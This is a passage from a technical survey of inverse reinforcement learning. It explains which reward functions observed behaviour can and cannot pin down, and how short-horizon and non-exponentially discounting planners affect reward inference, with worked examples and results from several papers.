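So far f(s, a) has been an average over what might happen next. If the reward R(s, a, s') also depends on the outcome s', even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose servicing a worn machine succeeds only half the time. The owner might earn nothing either way, or he might earn 10 when it succeeds and lose 10 when it fails. The expected reward of servicing is 0 in both cases, so the Q-values and his behaviour are the same.

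Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution, where S' stands for the next state. It covers any change that moves reward among the possible next states without changing the expected reward of any action. It also covers arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that cannot happen. Their results for a known, fixed environment can be set side by side:

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward she cannot rule out |
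|---|---|
| every Q-value | S'-redistribution |
| the policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent | S'-redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| every optimal action in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | positive scaling, potentials that are equal in all starting states, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |

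The Boltzmann-rational agent in the second row uses ordinary Q-values, without entropy bonuses. It leaves the same ambiguity as the entropy-regularised one.

An observer might also want to learn how the agent's reward ranks all policies, including bad ones, which would protect her if a learning algorithm stopped short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues left this case to future work, but part of the answer is easy. Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, S'-redistribution leaves it unchanged, and a positive factor scales every return equally, so none of these changes the ranking.

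A short argument suggests that only positive scaling and potential-based shaping preserve the ranking of all policies. A policy's expected return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Two linear functions that rank all policies the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Once the rewards are rescaled to remove the factor, their difference must earn the same expected total whatever the agent does. That difference is therefore potential-based on average in every state the agent can reach. So even an observer who knew the full ranking could not separate the owner's liking for service from his interest in the income.

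### Where the candidates part

In the original workshop, the three rewards in the first table make identical predictions, so the observer's choice among them matters only if something changes. The owner might start to care more about the future, with γ = 0.9, or he might know that the service has stopped working, so that a worn machine stays worn whatever he does. In both cases, he still gets the same reward for each action in each state. The table shows how often he would service a worn machine under each candidate reward.

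| Situation | Original rewards | v = 0 | v(sound) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| as observed, γ = ½ | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| γ = 0.9 | 86% | 71% | 96% |
| service has no effect, γ = ½ | 27% | 71% | 2% |

When the service has no effect, both actions lead to the same state, so only the immediate rewards matter. An owner with the original rewards then mostly runs the machine for its reward of 1. Under the myopic reward, the owner would behave the same way in every situation, because with v = 0 neither γ nor the transitions affect the choice.

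This result depends heavily on the assumption that his reward for each action is the same whatever the outcome. If the reward may depend on the outcome, a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) can vary with it, and shaping leaves the policy unchanged under any transitions. A candidate reward that differs from the true one only by such a term would correctly predict 27%. But the observer has never seen a service leave a worn machine worn, so any reward for that step fits her observations.

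The problem also arises when every outcome is common. Suppose a better mechanic raises the success rate of the service from 50% to 90%. If the owner earns nothing either way, the expected reward of a service stays at 0. If he earns 10 for a success and loses 10 for a failure, it rises from 0 to 9 − 1 = 8, and with the signs reversed it falls to −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change at all, S'-redistribution can give an action any expected reward in the new environment without affecting its expected reward in the old one. If the change affects enough states and actions, the old behaviour gives no guarantee about the new. This applies to any data source that can be computed from Q-values, including the behaviour of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents, but not if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

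### A second environment or a second discount factor

The observer can use the situations that separate the candidates to choose between them. Suppose he watches the owner again after the service has stopped working, and the owner's reward is still a function f(s, a) of state and action. The owner now services the worn machine 27% of the time. The logarithm of the odds 27/73 is about −1, so a service must earn him about 1 less than running the machine.

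In the original workshop the log-odds were 0.89. They equal the same −1 plus half the difference between the values of a sound and a worn machine, so that difference must be 3.78. The other differences between the rewards follow from this. For example, running a sound machine must earn 5 more than running a worn one, because the logarithm of 0.984/0.291 is 1.22 and 1.22 + 3.78 = 5. Only a constant added to all four rewards remains unknown, and it doesn't affect what he does.

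Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Two environments with discount factors γ and γ̃ and different or equal transitions are value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state s and action a

forces at least one of the functions w and w̃ to be constant. (E and Ẽ are the averages under the two sets of transitions.) The two sides are the changes to the reward that each environment would hide. If only constants can be hidden by both, then the behaviour of two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant.

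Observing two experts who share a reward but discount differently is often enough to identify that reward. For the working machine, any two different discount factors are enough. This method fails if actions don't affect the next state, because the agent's choices then never reflect the value of future states. If the two experts have different rewards, the equations will usually have no solution, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

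Meeting the condition may not be enough with real data. Cao and colleagues note that the equations can be close to unsolvable, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. With two discount factors, the observer of the machine has to divide by the difference between them. This multiplies an error in the log-odds by 2.5 if the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and by 100 if they are 0.5 and 0.51.

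A second environment narrows down the reward less when the reward depends on the outcome. If the discount factor stays the same, no collection of environments can reveal a potential-based term, but the term never causes a wrong prediction there either. Observing an expert with a different discount factor γ̃ reveals it. For that expert, the term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is the sum of a proper shaping reward, γ̃Φ(s') − Φ(s), and a remainder, (γ − γ̃)Φ(s'), which rewards entering states with high potential if γ > γ̃ and low potential if γ < γ̃.

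### Assuming that only states matter

The observer can also try to use only one environment by assuming that the reward depends on the state alone. Amin and Singh made this assumption in their work on choosing environments, and she can sometimes test it. If the owner's reward did not depend on his action, the log-odds of servicing would be half the difference in value between a sound and a worn machine in both states. They are 0.89 when the machine is worn and −4.11 when it is sound, so no state-only reward fits this owner.

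Even when one reward function fits the behaviour, others may fit it too. For example, suppose a mouse in a maze of rooms painted black and white like a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring room at every step. If we add 1 to the reward for each white room and subtract 1/γ from the reward for each black one, a mouse in a white room gains 1 now and loses γ × 1/γ = 1 at the next step, wherever it goes. The colours alternate in the same way along every route from a given room, so the change never affects the mouse's choice.

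Cao and colleagues describe when this cannot happen. They call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If transitions are deterministic, or if each state has enough different actions to control the random outcomes, an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. On the chessboard, rooms are linked only to rooms of the same colour. A single room where the mouse may stay put would link the two colours.

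In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine built on the state-only assumption with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a network to tell an expert's steps from a learning agent's. The network's score contains a reward term and a separate potential-based term, which is meant to keep shaping out of the reward. To test transfer, they moved a wall in a maze and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, then trained new policies on the rewards learned before each change. State-only rewards worked much better in these tests than rewards that also depended on the action.

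Their theoretical justification relied on a similar linking condition. Cao and colleagues found that this condition was imprecise about the role of the agent's actions and, on some readings, too weak. For example, if there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the observer learns nothing from watching the agent. The method also doesn't help when the agent cares about its actions, as the owner of the machine does.

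### Agents with a deadline

A known deadline gives the observer some of the information that a second environment would, because as the deadline approaches, one owner behaves like several owners with different horizons. Suppose the workshop closes after a fixed number of steps and the entropy-regularised owner's rewards stay the same throughout. On the last step he has no future to consider, so he services a worn machine 27% of the time, the same rate as when the service has no effect. With two steps left, he services it 79% of the time.

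*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) covers this case for environments without randomness. There, an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 follows each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. By comparing how often the agent takes two paths from the same starting state, the observer learns the difference between their total rewards. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Under strong identifiability, she can also work out the reward of each step, up to a constant. She does this by solving a set of linear equations, one for each path, and the paths must differ enough for the equations to determine the step rewards up to that constant.

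On the chessboard, every path of a given length from a white room passes through the same sequence of colours. An extra reward for black rooms adds the same amount to all of these paths, so the agent's choices among them do not reveal whether it receives that reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that this kind of periodicity is the only obstacle if the agent can get from any combination of state and action to any other. The reward is then strongly identifiable, for a long enough deadline, if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every closed loop. The chessboard fails this condition because all its loops have even length. A maze where the mouse can stay in one of the rooms meets it, because staying is a loop of length 1. They therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to design a maze where it can stay still. A deadline of 2T_0 is long enough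 if, after T_0 steps, the mouse could be in any room and about to take any action.

This result can fail when the environment is random. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent whose next state is equally likely to be any state, whatever it does. One state earns 10 more than all the others, regardless of the action. Because the agent cannot influence which state comes next, it chooses its actions at random, as it would if every state earned the same. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random environments where the agent has enough control, meaning enough different actions in each state. They also allow a final reward at the deadline, provided the observer knows that reward.

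All this depends on the reward staying the same from step to step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drop that assumption and allow a different reward at each time t, for agents with a deadline T and no discounting. They also allow continuous states and actions. An entropy-regularised agent's behaviour then determines its rewards only up to terms of the form

h_t(s, a) = ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_(t+1)(s')], with ψ_(T+1) = 0

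and changes to events that have probability zero. These are potentials that vary with time and end at zero. An owner might, for example, value having a sound machine on the last day at 10, and dislike by the same amount every action on the day before that produces one. Along any path the terms telescope and leave, on average, only ψ_1(s_1), which the agent can no longer influence. The potential has to end at zero for the same reason as in episodic training.

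The two results are consistent. Suppose the hidden term h is the same at every step. On the last step ψ_(T+1) is zero, so h equals ψ_T(s) and cannot depend on the action. One step earlier, E[h(s')] must be the same for every action, or h would affect the agent's choices. This condition holds on the chessboard, where every move from a white room leads to a black one. If the mouse may also stay in a white room, h must be equal for white and black, and only a constant remains hidden.

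### How much data it takes

Unlimited data is unrealistic, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study how fast an observer's estimate improves with more demonstrations. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from a wall, and the observer estimates the weights from n demonstrations. Under their conditions, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the error. When the environment has no randomness and some set of weights reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

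The main condition for identifying the feature weights is that no weighted combination of the features is a hidden potential. If one is, the observer can add any amount of it to her estimate without changing the likelihood of the demonstrations, so more data never corrects that part of the estimate. If a combination is nearly a potential, estimating its weight takes a great many demonstrations.

The bounds hold even if the expert is not an entropy-regularised agent with a reward of the assumed form. In that case, the estimate converges at the same rate, but to the weights that best imitate the expert under the observer's model, which may have little to do with the expert's actual objective.

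## Fitting a short-horizon planner to an expert's demonstrations

The observer in the last section knew how far ahead the agent planned. People who build learning systems often give up that match on purpose. Their expert plans far ahead, but most IRL methods have to solve a planning problem for every reward they consider, which is much cheaper with a horizon of a few steps. The learner therefore looks for a reward that would make an h-step planner do what the expert did. (The next section turns to experts who are themselves short-sighted.)

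MacGlashan and Littman proposed fitting a short-horizon planner in 2015 as a compromise between imitation learning and intention learning. Imitation learning trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from features of the current state, without considering the action's effects. Intention learning is ordinary IRL, which requires computationally expensive long-range planning. The planning horizon determines how close their method is to each approach.

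### How the fit works

The learner is given recorded sequences of states and actions, along with the transition probabilities. It assumes that the expert chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(βQ^h(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The likelihood of a reward function is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded steps, and the learner looks for the reward function that maximizes this likelihood.

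The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a cell's colour or its distance from something. The learner improves the weights by gradient ascent, which repeatedly shifts them in the direction that raises the logarithm of the likelihood fastest. A recorded step (s, a) contributes

β × [∇Q^h(s, a) − Σ π(a'|s) ∇Q^h(s, a')]

where the sum runs over the actions a' and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the weights. The maximum in the usual recursion for V^h has no derivative at points where the best action changes. MacGlashan and Littman therefore replace it with an average of the Q-values, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities, as Babeş and colleagues had done in 2011 for the full horizon. A tree search from each recorded state then computes the values and their derivatives together.

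With h = 1, the derivatives of Q^1 are the features of the next state. Each recorded step raises the weight of any feature whose value in the state the expert moved to is higher than its average over the states the current policy would reach. Suppose an expert in a corridor is five cells from a blue goal and steps towards it, and the learner starts with all weights at zero. The distance to blue becomes 4, while the average over a step forward and a step back is 5, so the weight on distance changes by an amount proportional to −β. Early in the fit, every step towards the goal pushes this weight in the same direction, and the reward soon increases towards the goal. The weight of a feature that only marks blue cells would not change on this step, because neither neighbouring cell is blue.

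### Why the fitted reward resembles a value function

A one-step planner considers only the next reward, so to match the expert's choices, that reward has to account for the later rewards the expert considered. The expert compares actions by the average of R(s, a, s') + γV*(s'). If R depends only on the state entered, this sum is the value of arriving in s', including the reward on arrival. A one-step planner that receives this value as its reward acts as the expert does, by the same identity that made V* an ideal potential at the fork. MacGlashan and Littman therefore expect the reward at h = 1 to have the structure of V*.

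A planner with h = 0 would act at random under the usual definition, so h = 0 is treated as a special case in which the reward R(s, a) directly represents a preference for each action. The reward uses a separate copy of the state features for each action. It may resemble Q*, and fitting it is a form of imitation learning.

Learners at h = 0 and h = 1 behave differently when the environment changes. For the far-sighted owner of a worn machine, with γ = ½, the Q-values are 4 for servicing and 3 for running. A learner that uses these Q-values as its rewards at h = 0 will keep servicing the machine after servicing stops working. At h = 1, the learner uses the original rewards, 0 for servicing and 1 for running, plus half of V* for the next state. That half is 4 for a sound machine and 2 for a worn one. Once servicing fails, the machine ends up worn either way, so the learner compares 2 for servicing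 with 3 for running and stops servicing, as the owner would. It adapts because it predicts the state each action leads to and takes only that state's value from V*.

### Three tests with few demonstrations

The first experiment used a 30-by-30 grid in which the expert earned 1 for reaching a blue cell and −10 for entering a red, green or purple one. MacGlashan and Littman gave each learner four demonstrations, then tested it from two new starting positions and, in a third test, with the goal moved. The table gives the number of obstacles each learner hit on its way to the goal.

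| Learner | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree | 1 | 4 | failed | 0.27 |
| h = 0 | failed | failed | failed | 0.40 |
| h = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |
| h = 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 |
| h = 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |

The decision tree is a standard imitation learner. With a horizon of 45, the planner can find the goal from any starting point in the test, so this setting represents ordinary IRL. Even a one-step planner reached the goal every time, and neither imitation learner did.

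Reaching the goal is a lenient measure of success, though. If the obstacles are the cells with a penalty of 10, as they probably are, then all six runs at h = 1 and h = 6 scored worse under the expert's own reward than if they had wandered among empty cells. Each entry is also a single run, so the difference between one obstacle and two means little.

MacGlashan and Littman also plotted the reward learned at h = 6. The expert's true reward jumps from cell to cell, while its value function rises smoothly towards the goal. The learned reward looked more like the value function, probably in part because of the choice of features. The short-horizon learners had five features for the type of cell and five more for the distance to the nearest cell of each type, and a weighted sum of distances changes gradually from cell to cell. The learner with h = 45 had only the five cell-type features, so it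 could not have learned a smoothly rising reward at any horizon. The comparison therefore varies both the features and the horizon.

The second test was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The learners had a single demonstration. In the "bad" version of it, the car starts at the top of the back slope and drives forward out of the valley, so the demonstration doesn't include any rocking. Given this demonstration, both imitation learners failed to get out from the bottom of the valley, while the planner got out in 147 steps with h = 1 and 141 with h = 4.

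A plot of the reward at h = 1 shows how. The demonstrated car was slowest at the back of the valley, so the learned reward is higher there at low or negative speed, even though the expert had only started there and presumably had no wish to be there. The learner backs up, drives forward, loses momentum on the front slope and goes back again. This brings it close to where the demonstration started, and from there it gets out. With a good demonstration that included the rocking, the imitators were faster than the planners, taking 107 and 115 steps against 134 and 139. MacGlashan and Littman suggest that the expert had backed up too far and that the planners tried to match its path.

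In the third test, the learner had to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad after two demonstrations. The easy starting point lay between those of the two demonstrations, and the hard one was much further away.

| Learner | Steps from easy start | Steps from hard start | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 34 | failed | 0.38 |
| h = 0 | failed | failed | 1.41 |
| h = 1 | 184 | 242 | 1.67 |
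| h = 3 | 188 | 115 | 4.15 |
| h = 5 | 57 | 72 | 29.50 |

Logistic regression, another imitation learner, did well from the easy start by repeating one of the demonstrations almost exactly. With h = 1 or 3, the craft took a long time to steady itself before reaching the pad. A horizon of five steps was long enough to plan a turn followed by a burst of thrust, but training took about 18 times as long as with one step.

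### What happens when the goal moves

A reward that contains the value of each state records means as well as ends. One way to tell them apart is to move the end. Suppose an expert walks along a corridor with places numbered 0 to 8 and earns 10 on reaching place 8, where the task ends. At each step it can move one place or stay, and γ is 0.9. Entering place n is then worth 10 × 0.9^(8−n), so a one-step planner with these numbers as its rewards walks straight to the goal:

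| Place entered | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step reward | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

If the goal is now moved to place 0, a far-sighted planner that has learned "10 for reaching the goal" heads there. The one-step planner, starting from place 4, still walks to place 8, because its reward encodes the route to the old goal.

In MacGlashan and Littman's grid, the short-horizon learners did find the moved goal, because their features included the distance to the nearest blue cell, which changes when the blue cell moves. In the corridor, too, a reward of 10 × 0.9^d, where d is the distance to the goal, would lead the one-step planner to the new place. This reward still encodes the route, but in a form that still works when the goal moves. If someone built a wall with a gap at one end between the agent and the goal, a reward based on straight-line distance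 would lead a one-step planner up against the wall, while a far-sighted planner would go round it.

Like the bonus tuned for the two-step planner at the fork, the fitted reward is specific to its horizon. With the corridor rewards, a two-step planner at place 7 earns 10 by entering the goal immediately, which ends the task, and 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 by staying for one step and then entering. It therefore stays, and because it faces the same choice each time it replans, it never enters the goal. Potential-based shaping with Φ = V* would again avoid this, but the shaping term depends on two states, so a weighted sum of a single state's features cannot express it.

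Errors in the model may also affect the learned reward. MacGlashan and Littman suggest that learning a reward with features for actions could compensate for a faulty model. Gros and Zanon's modified reward, which gave the owner extra reward for a service he believed useless, makes such a correction exactly.

### Why a horizon that is too short may fit better

A short horizon can save computation. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can also make the learner more accurate when demonstrations are scarce. Their expert is optimal for a reward function R_0 and a discount factor γ_0. The learner sees N of the expert's state-action pairs, picks a discount factor γ̂ no higher than γ_0, and fits a reward function using that discount factor. The loss is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learner's under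 R_0 and γ_0.

Their explanation is overfitting, where a model has so much freedom that it fits chance patterns in a small sample. They measure this freedom by |Π|, the number of policies that are optimal for some reward at a given discount factor γ̂. They prove that the set of such policies never shrinks as γ̂ rises. It contains a single policy when γ̂ = 0 and, under some conditions, nearly all policies as γ̂ approaches 1.

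The count of one at γ̂ = 0 rests on the strong assumption that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If the learner may choose any reward R(s, a), it can make any action the best in any state, so every policy is possible even with γ̂ = 0. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that arbitrary rewards could make any policy optimal.

Their bound on the loss has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

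loss ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²] × √(log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max × (γ_0 − γ̂)/((1 − γ_0)(1 − γ̂))

where |S| is the number of states and R_max the largest possible reward. The first part, for errors in the fitted reward, grows with γ̂ and shrinks with more data. The second, for planning with the wrong discount factor, falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ_0. An intermediate value can therefore give the smallest total.

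The bound is far too loose to be useful for choosing that value. With γ_0 = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 R_max. For 100 states, 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the bound never drops below about 99 R_max, even if |Π| is 1 throughout. The proof also has a gap, because the error threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in the main text but grows with √N in the detailed derivation in the appendix. The evidence for a shorter horizon is therefore mainly experimental.

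Xu and colleagues adapted two standard IRL methods and tested them on four kinds of small grid, with 100 or 225 states and nine actions, using ten random grids of each kind. One method was based on linear programming, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and the other on maximum entropy, with a true horizon of 20 steps. They counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's. In every task and with every amount of data, both methods made the fewest errors with a discount factor or horizon below the true one. With limited data, errors generally fell and then rose sharply as the horizon grew.

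The best discount factor was high with very little data, fell sharply with a moderate amount and then gradually rose again, whereas the bound would suggest that it only rises with more data. Xu and colleagues explain the high initial value by noting that a learner who has seen the expert in only a few states needs long-range planning to work out what to do in the others, and that this need outweighs the risk of overfitting. With plentiful data, the linear-programming method did well even with a very low discount factor, because it could copy the expert state by state.

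They conclude that IRL should learn the horizon along with the reward, whereas the classic formulation takes the horizon as given. They do this by cross-validation, fitting a reward for each of 20 discount factors on 80% of the data and keeping the pair that best predicts the expert's actions in the remaining 20%. This did almost as well as choosing the discount factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than using the true discount factor.

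This is a good argument if the aim is to act like the expert. It is a weaker one if the aim is to find out what the expert wants, because a reward fitted with too low a discount factor has to make up for the missing future. Xu and colleagues' own description of the rewards that fit includes a shaping term with an arbitrary value function. One reward that always fits is

R(s, a) + (γ_0 − γ̂) × the average V* of the next state

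where R(s, a) is the expert's expected reward. Planning with γ̂ then gives exactly the expert's Q-values. (Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided method would construct the same reward if its heuristic were V*.) For the owner of the machine, whose true discount factor is ½, the formula gives:

| γ̂ | Run when worn | Service when worn | Run when sound | Service when sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
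| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

All three rows produce the same behaviour in the original workshop. As γ̂ falls, the learned rewards change from the owner's own rewards to his Q-values, and servicing becomes rewarding in itself. Below γ̂ = 0.25, the learner keeps servicing the machine even when the service no longer works. The grid experiments could not reveal this kind of error, because the learner was compared with the expert only in the environment where the expert had acted.

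### Giving the distant future a place of its own

Xu, Gao and Hsu, in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applied the short-horizon idea to much larger problems, such as simulated walking robots and a racing game seen through raw images. At each moment, their planner samples many random sequences of controls over the next h steps and weights them so that cheap ones count most. The method then lowers the cost of the states in the expert's next h steps and raises the cost of the states that the planner favours. It needs only the expert's states, since the cost it learns does not depend on the controls. (A fixed penalty for large controls is separate.)

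They prove that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task, T, whereas with simple imitation they can grow in proportion to T². If the KL divergence between each short plan and the expert's is at most ε, the total variation distance between the distributions of states visited over the whole task is less than T√(ε/2). Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the guarantee is informative only if ε is below two millionths.

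Without noise, the method roughly matched the best competing algorithm on most tasks. It outperformed the competing algorithms when noise disturbed the expert's controls. On a hopping robot with strong noise, it achieved 96% of the expert's return, while the next-best algorithm achieved 43%.

This planner has no terminal value, so the learned cost has to account for anything that matters after the horizon. In principle it could, as the one-step rewards did in the corridor. But on the hopping robot without noise, the planner with a 5-step horizon quickly reached a score of about 1,100 and stayed there, while the expert scored 3,222. With 20 steps the score passed 3,000. With 100 it was only slightly higher, at 3,083, and learning took more than ten times as many simulated steps. Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that planning locally may tie the learned cost to the planner, and they leave open whether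 the cost would work with a different one.

In a more recent method, *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) use the score of a discriminator network like AIRL's as the reward for each step. A second network learns the value of each state under that reward, and the planner uses it as a terminal value to account for rewards beyond its horizon. They tested this on a simulated vehicle with four demonstrations of driving to a goal. The planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, though the whole task could be up to 15 times longer. The vehicle started anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square, most of it far from the demonstrations, and reached the goal from many more places than one trained by a similar method without planning.

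With a separate value function, the reward no longer has to describe the route, but it still can. As in SLOPE, a perfectly trained terminal value cancels any potential in the reward, so the vehicle drives the same way whether the guidance is in the reward or in the terminal value. The discriminator's score also becomes uninformative if the learner imitates the expert perfectly. The best discriminator could not tell the two apart and would score every step zero, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

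Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, keep the reward and the guidance separate by adding the guidance explicitly. They propose choosing a reward that is easy to plan with from the many that share a policy. Their potential for each state is the midpoint between V* and the value of taking the best first action and then acting at random. They derive this potential loosely from a bound on how far ahead a learner has to plan. The bound no longer applies at the midpoint, because it would require the logarithm of a zero or negative quantity.

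They tested the potential on a 5-by-5 grid with DQN, a common learning algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network. Averaged over 500 runs, DQN found the optimal solution faster with the shaped reward than with the original. With a third reward, which maximum-entropy IRL had inferred from the optimal policy, DQN got stuck before reaching the goal, although all three rewards have the same optimal policy.

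Cooke and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not claim to have reduced the computation IRL needs. Their potential requires V*, and they point out that anyone who has V* can use it as the reward and act greedily, without planning. They hope that an IRL algorithm could instead improve a rough potential as it runs. Because the algorithm itself would have added the potential, it could subtract it at the end. MacGlashan and Littman's learner cannot do this, since its fitted weights do not separate the goal from guidance on how to reach it.

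## Observing a short-sighted agent: what its behaviour leaves undetermined

The learners in the last section planned a few steps ahead to copy experts who planned much further ahead. In this section, the observed agent is a receding-horizon controller, and the observer wants to know which reward it plans with. We first assume that the observer has unlimited data, knows exactly what each action does and knows the agent's horizon.

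Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the main results for this case. They replace the weight γ^t on a reward t steps ahead with a general discount function d(t), where d(0) = 1 and d(t) is always between 0 and 1. Their main interest is hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which fits the behaviour of people and other animals better than exponential discounting does. Another case is bounded planning, where d(t) is 1 up to step n and 0 afterwards. Such an agent counts n + 1 rewards, so its horizon h is n + 1. The short-horizon planners in the earlier examples also discount within the horizon, so their d(t) is γ^t for t < h and 0 otherwise.

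Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future, so Skalse and Abate assume that every task ends within a fixed number of steps.

### Agents that abandon their plans

In one example, a person is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. Instead of joining or exercising, the person can go home for a reward of 0. The person gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + t).

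- Before joining, the plan to join, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.
- After joining, the rest of that plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

So the person wants to join and exercise, but once a member prefers to go home. This cannot happen with exponential discounting, because a delay multiplies the value of every plan by the same factor. Exponential discounting is the only kind with this property, a result that Skalse and Abate trace to Strotz (1955). With any other kind, it is no longer obvious which policy is best for the agent, and they define three candidates:

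| Type of agent | How it chooses | At the gym |
|---|---|---|
| resolute | makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it | joins and exercises |
| naive | makes the best plan from the current state, takes the first action and plans again | joins and goes home |
| sophisticated | takes the best action given what it will actually do later | never joins |

A receding-horizon controller is naive, because it takes the first action of each plan as if it would carry out the rest. The machine owner whose workshop closes after three steps is closer to the resolute type, because he keeps the same deadline throughout.

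Bounded planners also change their plans at the gym, but in the opposite direction. A planner that adds up only the next two rewards, without discounting, includes the costs of joining and exercising but not the benefits, so it goes home. If someone gave it a membership, its total for exercising would be −16 + 30 = 14, compared with 0 for not exercising, so it would exercise.

The agent in the worked example that kept waiting outside the first room was naive too. A sophisticated version would take its later choices into account. If it expected to wait again, waiting would score −3.04 and walking in −0.81, so it would walk in. If it expected to walk in at the next step, waiting would score −0.79, so it would wait. The only fixed rule consistent with its predictions is to choose at random, waiting with a probability of about 0.9%. Skalse and Abate prove that a sophisticated agent always has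 a fixed rule without randomness if the task must end within a set number of steps, and give an example where it has none because the task can go on indefinitely.

### What a short-sighted policy fixes

Noise makes a naive agent's behaviour more informative, as it does for far-sighted agents. Skalse and Abate therefore study a Boltzmann-naive agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ^N(s, a)). Here Q^N(s, a) is the expected reward for action a plus the weighted rewards of the best plan from the next state. For an h-step planner, Q^N(s, a) is the Q^h(s, a) from the earlier sections.

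The probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the Q-values there. Two rewards R_1 and R_2 therefore lead to the same behaviour exactly when some function Φ satisfies

Q_2^N(s, a) = Q_1^N(s, a) − Φ(s) for every state s and action a

Skalse and Abate call this naive potential shaping and show that the behaviour determines the reward up to such changes. They define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way, using the Q-values of a sophisticated agent, and prove the corresponding result. The observer has one free number per state, as with a far-sighted entropy-regularised agent, and still cannot detect changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same.

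For any Φ, some reward R_2 satisfies the equation. To find it, start with the states from which the task ends at the next step, and subtract Φ(s) from each reward there. Then work backwards. For an h-step planner, the expected new reward in an earlier state is

Q_1^h(s, a) − Φ(s) − γ × (the average new V^(h−1) of the next state)

and the last term depends only on rewards already worked out.

In the 1999 theorem, the shaping reward is simply γΦ(s') − Φ(s), whatever the environment. Naive potential shaping generally has no such formula. A far-sighted agent uses the same value function at every step, so lowering the Q-values in s' by Φ(s') lowers the value of arriving there by the same amount. An h-step planner chooses its action in s' by Q^h, but from the state before, it values s' by V^(h−1), which may change by a different amount. That amount depends on the rewards and on where the actions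 lead. (With h = 1 there is nothing to look up, and naive shaping just subtracts Φ(s) from every reward in state s.)

The fork, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 on the left and 10 at the end of a longer road on the right, shows how different the two kinds of shaping can be. Suppose the task ends when the agent reaches the dead end L, as the results require, and the agent plans two steps ahead with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 18 at R1, 20 at R2 and 0 elsewhere.

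| Step | Original reward | After naive shaping, h = 2 | After ordinary shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to L | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S to R1 | 0 | 0 | 16.2 |
| R1 to R2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 to the end | 10 | −10 | −10 |

Both kinds of shaping turn the prize of 10 into a loss of 10. Ordinary shaping compensates with an extra 16.2 on the way, so a far-sighted agent still values going right at 16.2 − 8.1 = 8.1. Naive shaping does not compensate for the loss, but this does not affect the two-step planner's choice at S, because its plan does not reach the last step. Ordinary shaping would change that choice to going right, because the planner would count the 16.2 but not the later loss.

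### When the hidden part matters

An observer who only wants to predict the same planner in the same environment can use any reward that fits. The trouble starts when she gives the inferred reward to a planner that looks further ahead, perhaps because she wants a machine to pursue the agent's goals more competently than the agent does. At the fork, the possible rewards then recommend different actions:

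| Rewards | h = 1: left / right | h = 2: left / right | Far-sighted: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 8.1 |
| prize of −10 instead of 10 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −8.1 |
| leaving R1 costs 20 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −18 | 1 / −9.9 |

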